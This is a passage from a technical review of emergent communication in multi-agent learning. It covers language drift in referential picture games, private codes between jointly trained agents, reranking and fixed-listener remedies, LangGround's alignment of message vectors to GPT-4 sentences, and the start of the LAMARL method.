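| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Random human caption | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| Human caption chosen by word overlap | 73% | 82% | 87% |

The speaker trained on reward alone worked best with its own listener, but people who played with it guessed no better than chance, as one would expect from the counting argument about arbitrary codes.

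More surprisingly, all four speakers whose English-producing weights were trained on the reward did worse with people than a plain captioner that had never played the game, even though they had started from English. Fine-tuning without a KL penalty raised success with the joint listener by 5 points and lowered success with people by 16. Adding the penalty recovered 7 of those 16 points but reduced the gain with the joint listener to 2. The judges of these four speakers worked in a separate session from the judges of the captioners and rerankers, so some of the difference could come from the judges. That is unlikely to explain a 16-point loss, especially as the fixed listener also did badly with the speaker trained without the penalty.

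Of the models, the noisy channel speaker did best with human listeners, who guessed the right image 86% of the time. They scored 81% with randomly chosen human captions and 87% with human captions that a word-overlap rule had picked with knowledge of the distractor. With 400 judgments, each score from human listeners has a margin of error of about 4 points. The noisy channel speaker's lead over plain captioning is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the product of experts speaker's lead of 0 to 3 points could be.

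Speakers' success with the joint listener was a poor predictor of their success with people. For the nine trained speakers that used English, the two success rates differed by up to 23 points. Success rates with the fixed listener were always within 8 points of those with people, and usually much closer.

### Measuring three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues proposed measuring structural language drift by log p(m), the log-probability of the message under a language model that is not given the pictures. They measured semantic drift by log p(m | t), the message's log-probability under a captioning model that is given the target. They also counted how many of the message's words, and how many of its three-word sequences, occur in the human captions of the target. A lower score on any of these measures means more drift.

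| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m \| t) | Word overlap | Three-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, most probable words | −8.63 | −7.72 | 73% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 33% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 70% | 22% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 78% | 18% |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 63% | 18% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 71% | 24% |
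| Product of experts, λ = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 78% | 30% |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 76% | 30% |

The speaker that scored −442 produced messages such as "it is camping" with the last word repeated over and over, much like the repetition Lee and colleagues saw in their translation game. With λ = 0.1, the multi-task speaker sent "mike is jenny on the the tent". It used the right words (its word overlap is among the highest) but did not form a sentence with them.

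The semantic score, log p(m | t), is low for a garbled sentence because such a sentence is improbable with or without the target picture. Subtracting log p(m) shows how much the picture raises the probability of the message. For the plain captioner the difference is 0.91, so the picture makes a typical message about 2.5 times as probable. For the noisy channel it is 1.43, or about 4 times, which suggests that its messages are more specific to the target. For the multi-task speaker with λ = 0.1 the difference is negative, so the picture makes a typical message less probable.

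Semantic drift can still occur when the captioner is frozen, because the captioner's samples include mistakes, and a reranker that is rewarded for a particular mistake will keep choosing it. For example, the product of experts with λ = 0 sent the message "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether the measures predicted which individual messages people would understand. Word overlap did so for six of the nine speakers, the structural score for three, and log p(m | t) for none. No measure did so for the noisy channel speaker. One likely reason is that none of the measures accounts for the distractor, so a fluent, true sentence scores highly even if it fits both pictures equally well.

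That failure is pragmatic drift. It is measured as success with the joint listener minus success with people, but this difference is not necessarily zero when there is no drift. With random human captions, which cannot drift, it was −7 points, because people understand English better than a small network does. A difference of zero may therefore hide some drift.

### A private code made of true sentences

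To test whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues removed the other two kinds of drift. They replaced the captioner's 20 samples with human captions of the target image, so that every message the speaker could send was in fluent English and true of the image. A product-of-experts reranker, trained jointly with the listener, then learned which caption to send. In two further versions, they also let the reward change the image-recognition networks.

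| Weights that learned from reward | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

When the agents could adapt more to each other, they did better together, but people did worse with the same kind of message. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people could only guess. The joint listener still picked correctly.

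A code like this is easy to build. Identifying one of two pictures takes a single yes-or-no signal, and a choice among five or six captions can carry more than that. Suppose both pictures show both children. If the agents can detect which picture is slightly brighter, the speaker can send a caption about Mike when the target is the brighter one and a caption about Jenny when it is the darker one. The listener will always choose correctly and every caption will be true, but a person reading the captions won't be able to tell which picture is the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that the agents used a code of this sort, and mention pixel intensity as one possible cue. Retraining the image networks would make such cues easier to pick up.

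The fall in human success from 92% to 88% is not conclusive on its own. If each figure again rests on 400 judgments, a drop of that size could occur by chance about one time in seventeen. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap widening by 12 points. At the least, the experiment shows that 8 points of extra success in training did not help people.

### Training with a listener that doesn't learn

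A speaker and listener can develop a private agreement only if both are learning, so an obvious remedy is to keep the listener fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers, using the fixed listener to provide the reward.

| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
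| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 87% | 88% |

The remedy improved fine-tuning and the product of experts by 5 or 6 points in games with people. It hardly changed the noisy channel and made the multi-task speaker slightly worse. Fine-tuning was still no better than plain captioning.

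There was also a gap between the fixed listener and people, of 12 points for the multi-task speaker and 7 for the product of experts. The fixed listener can't develop a code with the speaker, but it makes mistakes, and a speaker trained against it for long enough can learn which odd captions it happens to interpret correctly. The noisy channel had the smallest gap under both kinds of training. Its reranker scores a caption by how much better it matches one picture than the other, which may leave less room for associations unrelated to meaning.

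Fine-tuning can help when the fixed listener is better. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, as a frozen listener. The speaker, a captioner built on GPT-2, learned with plain REINFORCE to describe a photograph so that CLIP could find it among 100. People then used the captions to look for the photograph among ten similar ones. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the captioner's original captions, 47.6% with its captions after fine-tuning, and 42.8% with captions from the web pages the photographs came from.

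Fine-tuning moved the captions away from the text the model was trained on, with their BLEU score falling from 7.32 to 3.92, yet people found the fine-tuned captions more useful. The web captions were often vague ("digital art selected for the #" is one example), and fine-tuning replaced vague words with visible details such as colours. Drift from a body of text does harm only to the extent that the text was useful to the listener. Like the fine-tuned speakers of 2020, this speaker saw only the target, so it learned to be more descriptive in general.

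### What the frozen model never says

Lazaridou and colleagues note that the main limit of reranking is that the reward affects which sample the speaker sends but not which samples the captioner produces. If none of the 20 captions distinguishes the two pictures, even the best reranker can't help. The researchers expected this to be a serious problem with more general language models such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the situation.

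If the frozen model produces a useful message with probability q, the chance that at least one of N samples is useful is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With 20 samples, this chance is 88% for q = 10%, 18% for q = 1% and 2% for q = 0.1%. Reaching 90% with q = 1% would take about 230 samples.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a general version of this argument for "best-of-N" sampling, where a model produces N answers and a scorer picks the best. They define coverage using the ratio of an answer's probability under an ideal model to its probability under the actual model. When that ratio exceeds N, N samples will usually miss the answer. They prove that the share of such cases determines, up to a constant factor, how far best-of-N falls short. A reranker that must learn its scores from reward is unlikely to do better.

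Reranking suits one-line captions far better than paragraphs. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), if each symbol contributes separately to the reward, the number of samples needed for a given improvement per symbol grows exponentially with the length of the message. Drawing more samples is also risky because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a larger selection is more likely to contain an answer that exploits the scorer's errors.

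One solution is to let the listener influence the caption while the model is still writing it. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) does this without further training. The method applies the noisy channel formula at each word, multiplying the captioner's probability by the probability that CLIP would pick the target from the caption so far, with an adjustable weight on each. A separate listener model picked the target out of ten very similar pictures 54.2% of the time with ordinary captions, 65.4% when CLIP reranked complete captions, and 77.3% when CLIP guided each word.

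People's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 65.7%, well short of the 81.7% they reached with human captions. An older method of steering captions, which used no separate listener, scored 77.5% with the machine listener but 54.0% with people. Its captions had become so unnatural that people struggled to follow them, even though no two agents had trained together.

### Speakers that can see both pictures

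Lazaridou and colleagues needed a reranker partly because their captioner could take in only one picture. Current vision-language models can receive the target and the distractor, along with text, in the same prompt. *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) reports a test of this on a related task, in which a model writes a text that should fit one picture but not another. When the prompt included the picture to be ruled out, the text fitted that picture better than the intended one in only 7 of 100 cases on one dataset and none of 100 on the other.

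A model that can see the alternatives can still describe the target poorly. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe one object in a photograph so that another person could find it. OpenAI's GPT-4o could see the whole scene, but people found the object 59.8% of the time with its descriptions, compared with 92.2% with spoken human descriptions.

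GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, did much better at first. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it described 12 similar baskets, one at a time, to a person who could ask questions. In the first round, people placed about 85% of the baskets correctly, compared with 80% when another person gave the descriptions. Over three more rounds with the same baskets, human pairs improved to over 90%, while accuracy with GPT-5.2 fell by about 15 points per round. The model kept introducing new words for baskets it had already described and sometimes described them in the wrong order. It ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the decline. In a few games between two copies of the model with reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100%.

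For a single description, the frozen model's repertoire is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. Reward can still improve on it, even with the method that did so badly then. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) used REINFORCE with a KL penalty to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to describe objects in photographs to a pre-trained listener. People's success with its descriptions rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, compared with 92.5% for human descriptions. The speaker saw the whole scene, the listener was fixed, and both were far larger than the networks of 2020. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but no experiment has separated their effects.

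The improved descriptions were also longer, averaging 18.1 words, compared with 15.4 before training and 3.4 for human descriptions. In another version, Wright and Suhr rewarded each word for moving the listener's guess closer to the object. The descriptions shrank to 4.4 words and still worked well with a different machine listener, but people's success rate fell to 73.9%, slightly below its level before training.

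## LangGround: aligning message vectors with a language model's sentences

In the picture games, the speaker sends one message and the listener makes one choice. Agents that act together over many steps often exchange lists of real numbers, which people can't read. LangGround, introduced in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024), still uses lists of numbers, but trains each message to lie close to the vector of an English sentence that a language model sent in the same situation. The method is intended for ad hoc teamwork, in which agents work with partners they have not trained with, eventually including people.

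### Two team tasks

In Predator Prey, three agents search a five-by-five grid for a prey that doesn't move. A game ends when all three have reached the prey, or after 20 steps. Li and colleagues used one version in which agents also see the cells around them (vision 1) and another in which they see only their own cell (vision 0). With vision 0, an agent can find the prey only by stepping on it, and its teammates have to keep searching unless it sends them the location.

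Urban Search and Rescue is harder. Three agents move between five connected rooms containing five bombs. Each bomb has a sequence of one to three colours, and the team must apply wire cutters of those colours in that order. An agent learns the sequence only by inspecting the bomb. The cutters come in three colours and each agent carries only two, so the agents often need each other's help. A game lasts at most 100 steps. In both tasks the main measure is the number of steps the team takes, and fewer is better.

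### Collecting the sentences

Li and colleagues first had teams of GPT-4 agents play both tasks in text. At every step, a program described what each agent could see, using sentence templates, and added its teammates' latest messages. GPT-4 replied with an action and a message to the team. The prompts explained the rules but didn't advise the agents on how to coordinate or what to communicate. In the rescue task, one agent wrote, "I am moving to Room 5 to search for more bombs."

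The researchers stored each message under its observation and action, which gave 1,893 entries for Predator Prey with vision 0, 2,493 with vision 1, and 2,550 for the rescue task. An OpenAI embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, then converted each message into a vector of 256 numbers. The language prior therefore comes from both GPT-4, which supplies the sentences, and the embedding model, which determines which sentences lie close together. Neither model is used again during training.

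### The loss

Each reinforcement-learning agent feeds its observation into an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory. A single layer of weights converts the LSTM's hidden state into a message c, also a vector of 256 numbers, and a learned gate controls whether the agent sends it. The agents average the messages they receive and use the average when choosing their next actions.

During training, the program looks up the agent's current observation and action in the stored data. If it finds an entry, the embedding e of that sentence becomes the reference for the agent's message. The full loss is

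L = L(reward) + λ · Σ [1 − cos(c, e)],

where the sum runs over all agents and time steps, and

cos(c, e) = (c · e) / (|c| |e|).

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the data contain no matching entry, the language term doesn't affect the message. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 in Predator Prey and 10 in the rescue task. The agents failed to learn the task when λ was too high, and their messages did not come to resemble the sentences when it was too low.

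Training on the reward still changes the weights that produce the messages, as it did in the multi-task captioning experiment. This can still change the messages, though the language term limits how much.

### From a vector to a sentence and back

Agents that trained together exchange the vectors directly. For an outside partner, LangGround compares the agent's vector with every stored sentence vector and shows the partner the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity. When the partner sends a sentence, the embedding model converts it into a vector that the agents receive without any lookup.

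Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the data contain three sentences. The table compares two possible messages, (3, 1) and (−2, 1), with each sentence.

| Stored sentence | Its vector | Similarity to (3, 1) | Similarity to (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prey here, moving down | (1, 0) | 0.95 | −0.89 |
| I found the prey, come here | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| Moving left to search | (0, −1) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

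For the message (3, 1), the first similarity is 3 / √10 ≈ 0.95, and the partner reads "No prey here, moving down". If GPT-4 sent that sentence in the same situation, the message adds 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 to the language term.

The message (−2, 1) points away from all three sentences, but the lookup still returns "I found the prey, come here" because its score of −0.18 is the highest. The partner gets a fluent sentence that is quite possibly false. Every sentence comes from GPT-4, so even an untrained network's vectors would translate into fluent English, and fluency is no evidence that LangGround works. The translations can show semantic drift but not structural drift.

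The translation also loses information. The message (30, 10) gives the same sentence as (3, 1), because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. A trained teammate still receives different numbers and could learn to interpret them differently, and the language term doesn't discourage this. With 256 numbers of 32 bits each, an agent can send 8,192 bits per step, while identifying one of 25 cells takes fewer than five. One could check for a private code by replacing each message in a trained team with the embedding of its translation and seeing whether the team gets slower, but Li and colleagues don't report this test.

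### Learning curves

Li and colleagues compared LangGround with five other methods, training each three times from different random starts:

- noComm agents send no messages.
- IC3Net has a similar architecture to LangGround but no language term, which makes it the closest comparison.
- aeComm, from *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), trains messages so that a second network can reconstruct the agent's observation from them.
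- VQ-VIB and protoComm agents choose among 58 learned tokens, each with its own position in a vector space. The second of these comes from *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*.

In Predator Prey with vision 1, LangGround ended up performing as well as IC3Net and aeComm. With vision 0, it matched aeComm and did better than the other methods. In the rescue task, it finished in fewer steps than all five other methods after the same amount of training, and its three runs varied much less. On a ten-by-ten grid with vision 1, it beat IC3Net and noComm.

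Li and colleagues show these results only as curves. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for most of the same methods, from experiments with GLC, its successor to LangGround. A GLC agent sends a code of only 32 bits. During training, a small network expands the code into 256 numbers, and a language term like LangGround's pulls these towards GPT-4's sentences. Another term makes messages more alike when different agents send them at about the same time. The table shows the average number of steps to finish each task.

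| Method | Predator Prey, vision 1 | Predator Prey, vision 0 | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| noComm | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |
| IC3Net | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| aeComm | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| VQ-VIB | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| LangGround | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| GLC | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |

With vision 1, communication barely matters, so the task is a poor test of the methods. With vision 0, LangGround is 4.2 steps faster than IC3Net, but aeComm does equally well without using human language. IC3Net's training seems not to have encouraged agents to put their observations into their messages, and matching English sentences seems to be one of several ways to encourage this. In the rescue task, LangGround no longer leads the other communicating methods, and VQ-VIB is slightly ahead.

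Du and colleagues also tried larger versions of Predator Prey with vision 0. On a 15-by-15 grid with eight predators and three prey, LangGround teams succeeded in 58% of games, compared with 52% for IC3Net, 68% for aeComm and 79% for GLC. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten predators and four prey, the rates were 40%, 35%, 58% and 72%. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used the same general training settings for every method, so these results may understate LangGround's performance. Still, the language term reduced performance little or not at all in these tests, which was Li and colleagues' main claim about it.

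### How close the messages come to the sentences

Over 100 test games, Li and colleagues compared each message with the sentence GPT-4 had sent in the same situation. They measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors and the BLEU score between the retrieved sentence and GPT-4's. Their BLEU scale runs from 0 to 1, so 0.45 here corresponds to 45 on the scale used for the translation games.

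| Task | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, vision 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Predator Prey, vision 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Rescue | 0.79 | 0.42 |

They call these figures gains over methods without a language term, but they did not measure those methods because they assumed the scores would be no better than chance. Du and colleagues' results support this assumption and show that the alignment comes from the language term. When they removed the term from GLC, its cosine similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.06 and its BLEU score from 0.65 to 0.04.

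It is harder to tell how much of the meaning the translation preserves. A similarity of 0.82 means that about a third of the message's squared length (1 − 0.82² = 0.33) lies outside the direction of the reference sentence. That third may include noise as well as information that a trained teammate uses but the translation omits.

BLEU is also a lenient measure here, because GPT-4's messages about this game use much the same words. Suppose the right sentence is "Converging on prey location at (3,3)" and the lookup returns the same sentence with (1,3). Counting the coordinates as one word, five of the six words match and the BLEU score is 0.76. That is well above the average in any of the three tasks, but a partner who trusted the sentence would go to the wrong cell. A better measure would be how often the translation gives the correct location, which Li and colleagues don't report.

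The clusters of messages do show that the vectors depend on the situation. One cluster from the vision 0 game contains messages sent by agents at (0, 3) who had not found the prey, and the closest stored sentence is "moving down from (0, 3)". Topographic similarity was 0.67 for LangGround and 0.37 for aeComm. Much of this order can arise without any English, however, since topographic similarity was already 0.54 for IC3Net, with a variation of 0.14 between runs.

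### When the sentences cover only part of the task

A team in a real task will encounter situations that the language-model players never described. Li and colleagues tested LangGround in such situations in two ways, and the results were very different.

In the first test, agents with vision 0 trained on games in which the prey never appeared at (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) or (3,3), then played games with the prey in one of those cells. They still completed the task. The cosine similarity of their messages to GPT-4's sentences was between 0.78 and 0.82, about the same as usual, and BLEU ranged from 0.27 to 0.72. The paper prints one translated message for each location, and three name the right cell, but the one for (1,1) directs teammates to (1,0).

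The four missing cells were easy to fill in because the training games covered all eight neighbours of each one. The second test, on the ten-by-ten grid with vision 1, removed much more. Agents trained with sentences for only some of the states, and Li and colleagues measured their messages in states without sentences.

| Share of states with sentences | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
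| Cosine similarity | 0.775 | 0.667 | 0.304 | 0.188 |
| BLEU | 0.633 | 0.498 | 0.308 | 0.224 |

(The figures for 100% must come from ordinary states, as there were none without sentences.)

When sentences cover three-quarters of the states, the messages in the remaining quarter stay fairly close to English. Alignment falls most between 75% and 50% coverage, and little remains at 25%. GLC shows the same pattern, with similarity falling from 0.83 to 0.25. Li and colleagues conclude that LangGround doesn't simply memorise a sentence for each state, which is true when coverage is high. But a method that needs sentences for most of the states is of limited use in a task with too many states to cover, and they acknowledge that the result depends on coverage and on the scale of the problem.

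The fall rules out one explanation of the high scores, that every message points at the average of the sentence vectors and carries no information. Sentences about the same game may all have similar vectors. If the typical similarity between two of them were 0.7, such a message would score about √0.7 ≈ 0.84 against each one. But agents sending such messages would also score high in states without sentences, where LangGround's agents scored lower.

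Even with perfect vectors, the lookup can only return sentences that are already in the data. If no stored sentence mentions a certain cell, an agent can't name that cell in English, even if its teammates can identify the cell from its vector.

### Mixed teams with a language-model partner

To test ad hoc teamwork, Li and colleagues teamed two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent. Each kind of team played 24 games, eight from each of three training runs. The table gives the average number of steps ± the standard deviation across games.

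| Team | Predator Prey, vision 1 | Predator Prey, vision 0 | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround only | 4.3 ± 1.20 | 10.9 ± 4.53 | 22.0 ± 4.24 |
| GPT-4 only | 6.8 ± 5.20 | 11.6 ± 5.30 | 15.9 ± 3.37 |
| LangGround and GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.76 | 15.5 ± 4.80 | 23.2 ± 10.61 |
| aeComm and GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.46 | 17.5 ± 4.60 | 20.3 ± 9.07 |
| noComm and GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.73 | 20.0 ± 0.00 | 32.4 ± 13.47 |

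Every mixed team was slower than the all-LangGround and all-GPT-4 teams, except that teams of aeComm and GPT-4 agents finished the rescue task faster than the all-LangGround teams. Mixed teams with LangGround did better than those with aeComm in Predator Prey but worse in the rescue task, where they took 23.2 steps and the aeComm teams took 20.3.

The number of games is too small for differences of this size. For vision 1, the standard error of the gap between LangGround and aeComm is

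√((5.76² + 6.46²) / 24) ≈ 1.8 steps,

and the gap itself is 1.8 steps, or one standard error. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten even if the methods were equally good. The same calculation gives 1.5 standard errors in LangGround's favour for vision 0 and 1.0 against it for the rescue task. Combining all three with equal weight leaves LangGround ahead by less than one standard error. It would take about 180 games per team to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 1.8 steps. The calculation also treats the 24 games as independent, although they come from only three trained teams, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

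LangGround's advantage over noComm is more convincing. It is 4.6 standard errors for vision 0, where the noComm teams ran out of time in every game, and 2.6 for the rescue task. But aeComm teams also clearly beat noComm teams in both, even though their vectors have no connection with English and GPT-4 received effectively random sentences. Two aeComm agents can still understand each other and coordinate their movements, so a comparison with noComm doesn't show that GPT-4, the third partner, understood anything.

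Li and colleagues attribute LangGround's advantage over the other two methods entirely to information shared in the aligned language. Their experiment can't establish this, because the three methods also produce agents that move differently. A direct test would keep the same LangGround agents and scramble only the sentences they exchange with GPT-4. If the team then became as slow as aeComm's, the advantage could be attributed to the language.

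They explain the rescue result by arguing that messages become more informative to outsiders in easy tasks, while in a demanding task the reward shapes them more strongly towards what trained teammates need. This is plausible, and it would be a case of pragmatic drift. However, they gave the language term ten times more weight in the rescue task, and the messages were almost as similar to English there (0.79) as in Predator Prey. If the messages did become harder for GPT-4 to use, these measures barely showed it.

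Another possible reason is the kind of sentence in the data. GPT-4's messages in the rescue task include requests and instructions, such as asking a teammate to go to a certain room. Whether a request makes sense depends on what the teammates are doing, but the lookup during training uses only the agent's own observation and action. A translated message may therefore repeat an instruction that suited a different moment. Li and colleagues propose querying a language model during training, partly to capture beliefs, intentions and requests. The difference in the rescue task could also be due to chance.

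### Do the sentences also teach the agents what to do?

The stored messages come from competent players and often mention their next move. To match "moving down from (0, 3)", an agent's network must represent that move in the hidden state it also uses to choose its action. LangGround may therefore learn faster partly because the sentences contain hints about how to play.

Li and colleagues don't dispute this, and they use it to explain why the language term speeds up learning even though earlier work found that extra training goals for messages reduced performance. They think the sentences guide the agents' actions by rewarding imitation and give the agents a meaningful way to represent what they observe.

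The language term helped most where the GPT-4 teachers played better than the agents would have alone, which fits this account. In Du and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 teams were faster than IC3Net teams with vision 0 (11.6 steps against 15.0) and in the rescue task (15.9 against 20.4), and LangGround improved on IC3Net in both. With vision 1, GPT-4 was slower than IC3Net, and LangGround improved on IC3Net by only 0.2 steps. However, this pattern rests on only three tasks, and there was little room to improve with vision 1.

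If agents can learn good moves from the sentences, they can also learn bad ones. Li and colleagues argue that GPT-4's mistakes don't directly affect the agents' performance, because LangGround uses only its messages. But in one of their transcripts, GPT-4 announces a move to a room it can't reach from its current room. An agent in the same position is unlikely to copy the move exactly, since the game doesn't allow it, but the message would still say that help was on the way.

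One could separate the effect of language from that of imitation by replacing each stored sentence's embedding with a random vector of 256 numbers and training as before. The agents would receive just as many hints about good play, but similar sentences would no longer have similar vectors. Any advantage of the real embeddings over random ones would come from the structure of human language. Neither Li and colleagues nor Du and colleagues ran this control. Du and colleagues found that removing the language term slowed GLC from 9.1 to 10.9 steps with vision 0, but this change removes both the hints and the language.

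### A language model in place of people

Li and colleagues describe the communication as interpretable by people in the paper's title, but they report no experiment with people. They explain that they lacked the time and resources, and that they used GPT-4 agents to imitate human teammates. They cite earlier evidence that such models can complete team tasks and communicate in a human-like way. In their conference slides, they state that LangGround agents share information accurately with humans and understand new messages from them, but they give no results from human participants. The slides' table of mixed teams also omits the rescue task.

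The GPT-4 partner in the test was new to the agents, but it was an especially easy partner because GPT-4 also wrote the sentences they learned from. It describes a grid cell by its coordinates, as the training data do, so the embedding of its message will land near vectors the agents learned in training. A person might instead type "over here, top left". The embedding model may place that sentence near the equivalent one with coordinates, but no experiment has tested this.

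*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) also provides some direct evidence about how well language models substitute for people. The routes the models took in a game resembled those of human players but were not identical.

A small test with people would have been feasible. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* had included one three years earlier, with agents whose tokens are points in a two-dimensional space. Participants saw a map of eight tokens labelled with the kinds of object they stood for, then a ninth token without a label, and chose which of two pictures it meant. They were right 70% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was far simpler than Predator Prey, but unlike BLEU, it measured whether people understood something new.

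### Work since LangGround

GLC is the most direct successor to LangGround, and its mixed teams did better. With a GPT-4 partner, GLC agents took 7.9 steps with vision 1, 14.2 with vision 0 and 18.7 in the rescue task, beating aeComm by 1.5, 2.8 and 0.7 standard errors. This is stronger evidence than LangGround's that agents trained with a language term make better partners for a language model. However, Du and colleagues did not test mixed teams without that term, so another part of GLC may explain the improvement. Their results for LangGround in mixed teams are almost identical to the original ones and should not count as an independent replication. Like Li and colleagues, they used a language model in place of a human.

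A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses on the listener, because small reinforcement-learning policies can act quickly but usually can't understand free text. Its method trains an autoencoder to compress messages written by a language model into short vectors, then trains the policy to act on these vectors. The agents can respond to messages they haven't seen before. The method avoids LangGround's difficulty with translating vectors into sentences, because it only has to turn sentences into vectors.

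An agent can also learn to work with strangers without being given a language. *From Following to Leading Adaptive Collaboration and Influence for Multi Agent Teaming*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, describes an agent called TALENTS that sorts recorded play into types of teammate, infers a new partner's type from their behaviour, and adapts during the game. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS earned more reward and higher ratings from participants than existing methods. LangGround has no comparable result with human partners.

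Other papers, including *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, now use LangGround's objective as a baseline. That paper replaces GPT-4's free-form sentences with a small language that the researchers define.

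## Agents taught a small fixed language while they learn to act

LangGround uses large pre-trained models to supply English sentences for its agents to copy and vectors that place similar sentences close together. Its agents might benefit from the pre-training, or simply from having any structured human language as a guide. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, helps to distinguish between these two possible explanations. Their agents, called LAMARL, learn a language of a few words that the researchers defined by hand, without sentences or weights from a large pre-trained model.

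### A language of compass points

In the main task, a version of Predator Prey, four agents hunt two prey on an 18-by-18 grid. Each agent knows its own position and sees the five-by-five block around it, which is 25 of the 324 cells, so it usually sees no prey and depends on its partners' reports. Agents use the language to report an observed prey's position on the grid as north, south, east, west, centre, or a combination such as "South East".

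The descriptions come from an oracle, a program of hand-written rules that describes any observation without mistakes. This is a considerable advantage over LangGround, whose stored sentences covered only the situations that GPT-4 teams happened to meet. Toquebiau and colleagues adapt the vocabulary to each task, for instance by adding colours where they matter. The agents need the oracle only during training, and afterwards they write their own messages.

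### From an observation to a partner's move

Suppose the compass words divide the grid into nine equal regions of six by six cells. An agent stands in row 14, column 13, counting from the top left, and sees a prey in row 15, column 15. One step of the game then goes as follows:

1. The observation encoder, a recurrent network, combines what the agent sees now with what it remembers.
2. A small network called the communication policy condenses the result into 16 numbers.
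3. The decoder turns these numbers into words, one at a time: "Prey South East".
4. All four agents' messages are joined into one broadcast, which every agent receives. Here the other three have seen nothing to report.
5. A partner in row 4, column 3 converts the broadcast into a vector with its language encoder. Another recurrent network, the communication encoder, combines this with earlier messages, so the partner can remember the report on later steps.
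6. The partner's policy takes in both its own observation and the messages. If training has gone well, moving down or right becomes more likely.

Naming one of nine regions takes about 3.2 bits, while naming one of 324 cells would take 8.3. The lost detail matters little here, because an agent near the middle of a region can see 25 of its 36 cells.

### Four losses

Each agent has its own weights and trains them on four losses at once. Two are the standard losses of multi-agent PPO. The policy loss is

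L(policy) = −E[ min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) ],

where r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. If a good action's probability rises from 20% to 30%, r is 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the formula counts this as only 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from such a large change in one update.

The estimate A depends on a value network, which predicts the total reward still to come. The network's loss is essentially the squared error of that prediction. The network receives every agent's observations, but it is used only during training, so the agents can still act separately afterwards.

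The caption loss trains the speaker. Like the captioner's loss in the picture game, it adds up −log p over the words of a description, which here comes from the oracle. If the decoder gives "Prey" a probability of 90%, then "South" 50% and "East" 80%, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02, mostly because of the low probability of "South".

The contrastive loss trains the listener. It uses the observations of the whole team, because the listener has to read everyone's messages together. One network converts the team's observations into a vector V, and the language encoder converts the matching descriptions into a vector E. For a batch of examples,

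L(contrast) = −Σⱼ cos(Vⱼ, Eⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ cos(Vⱼ, Eₖ).

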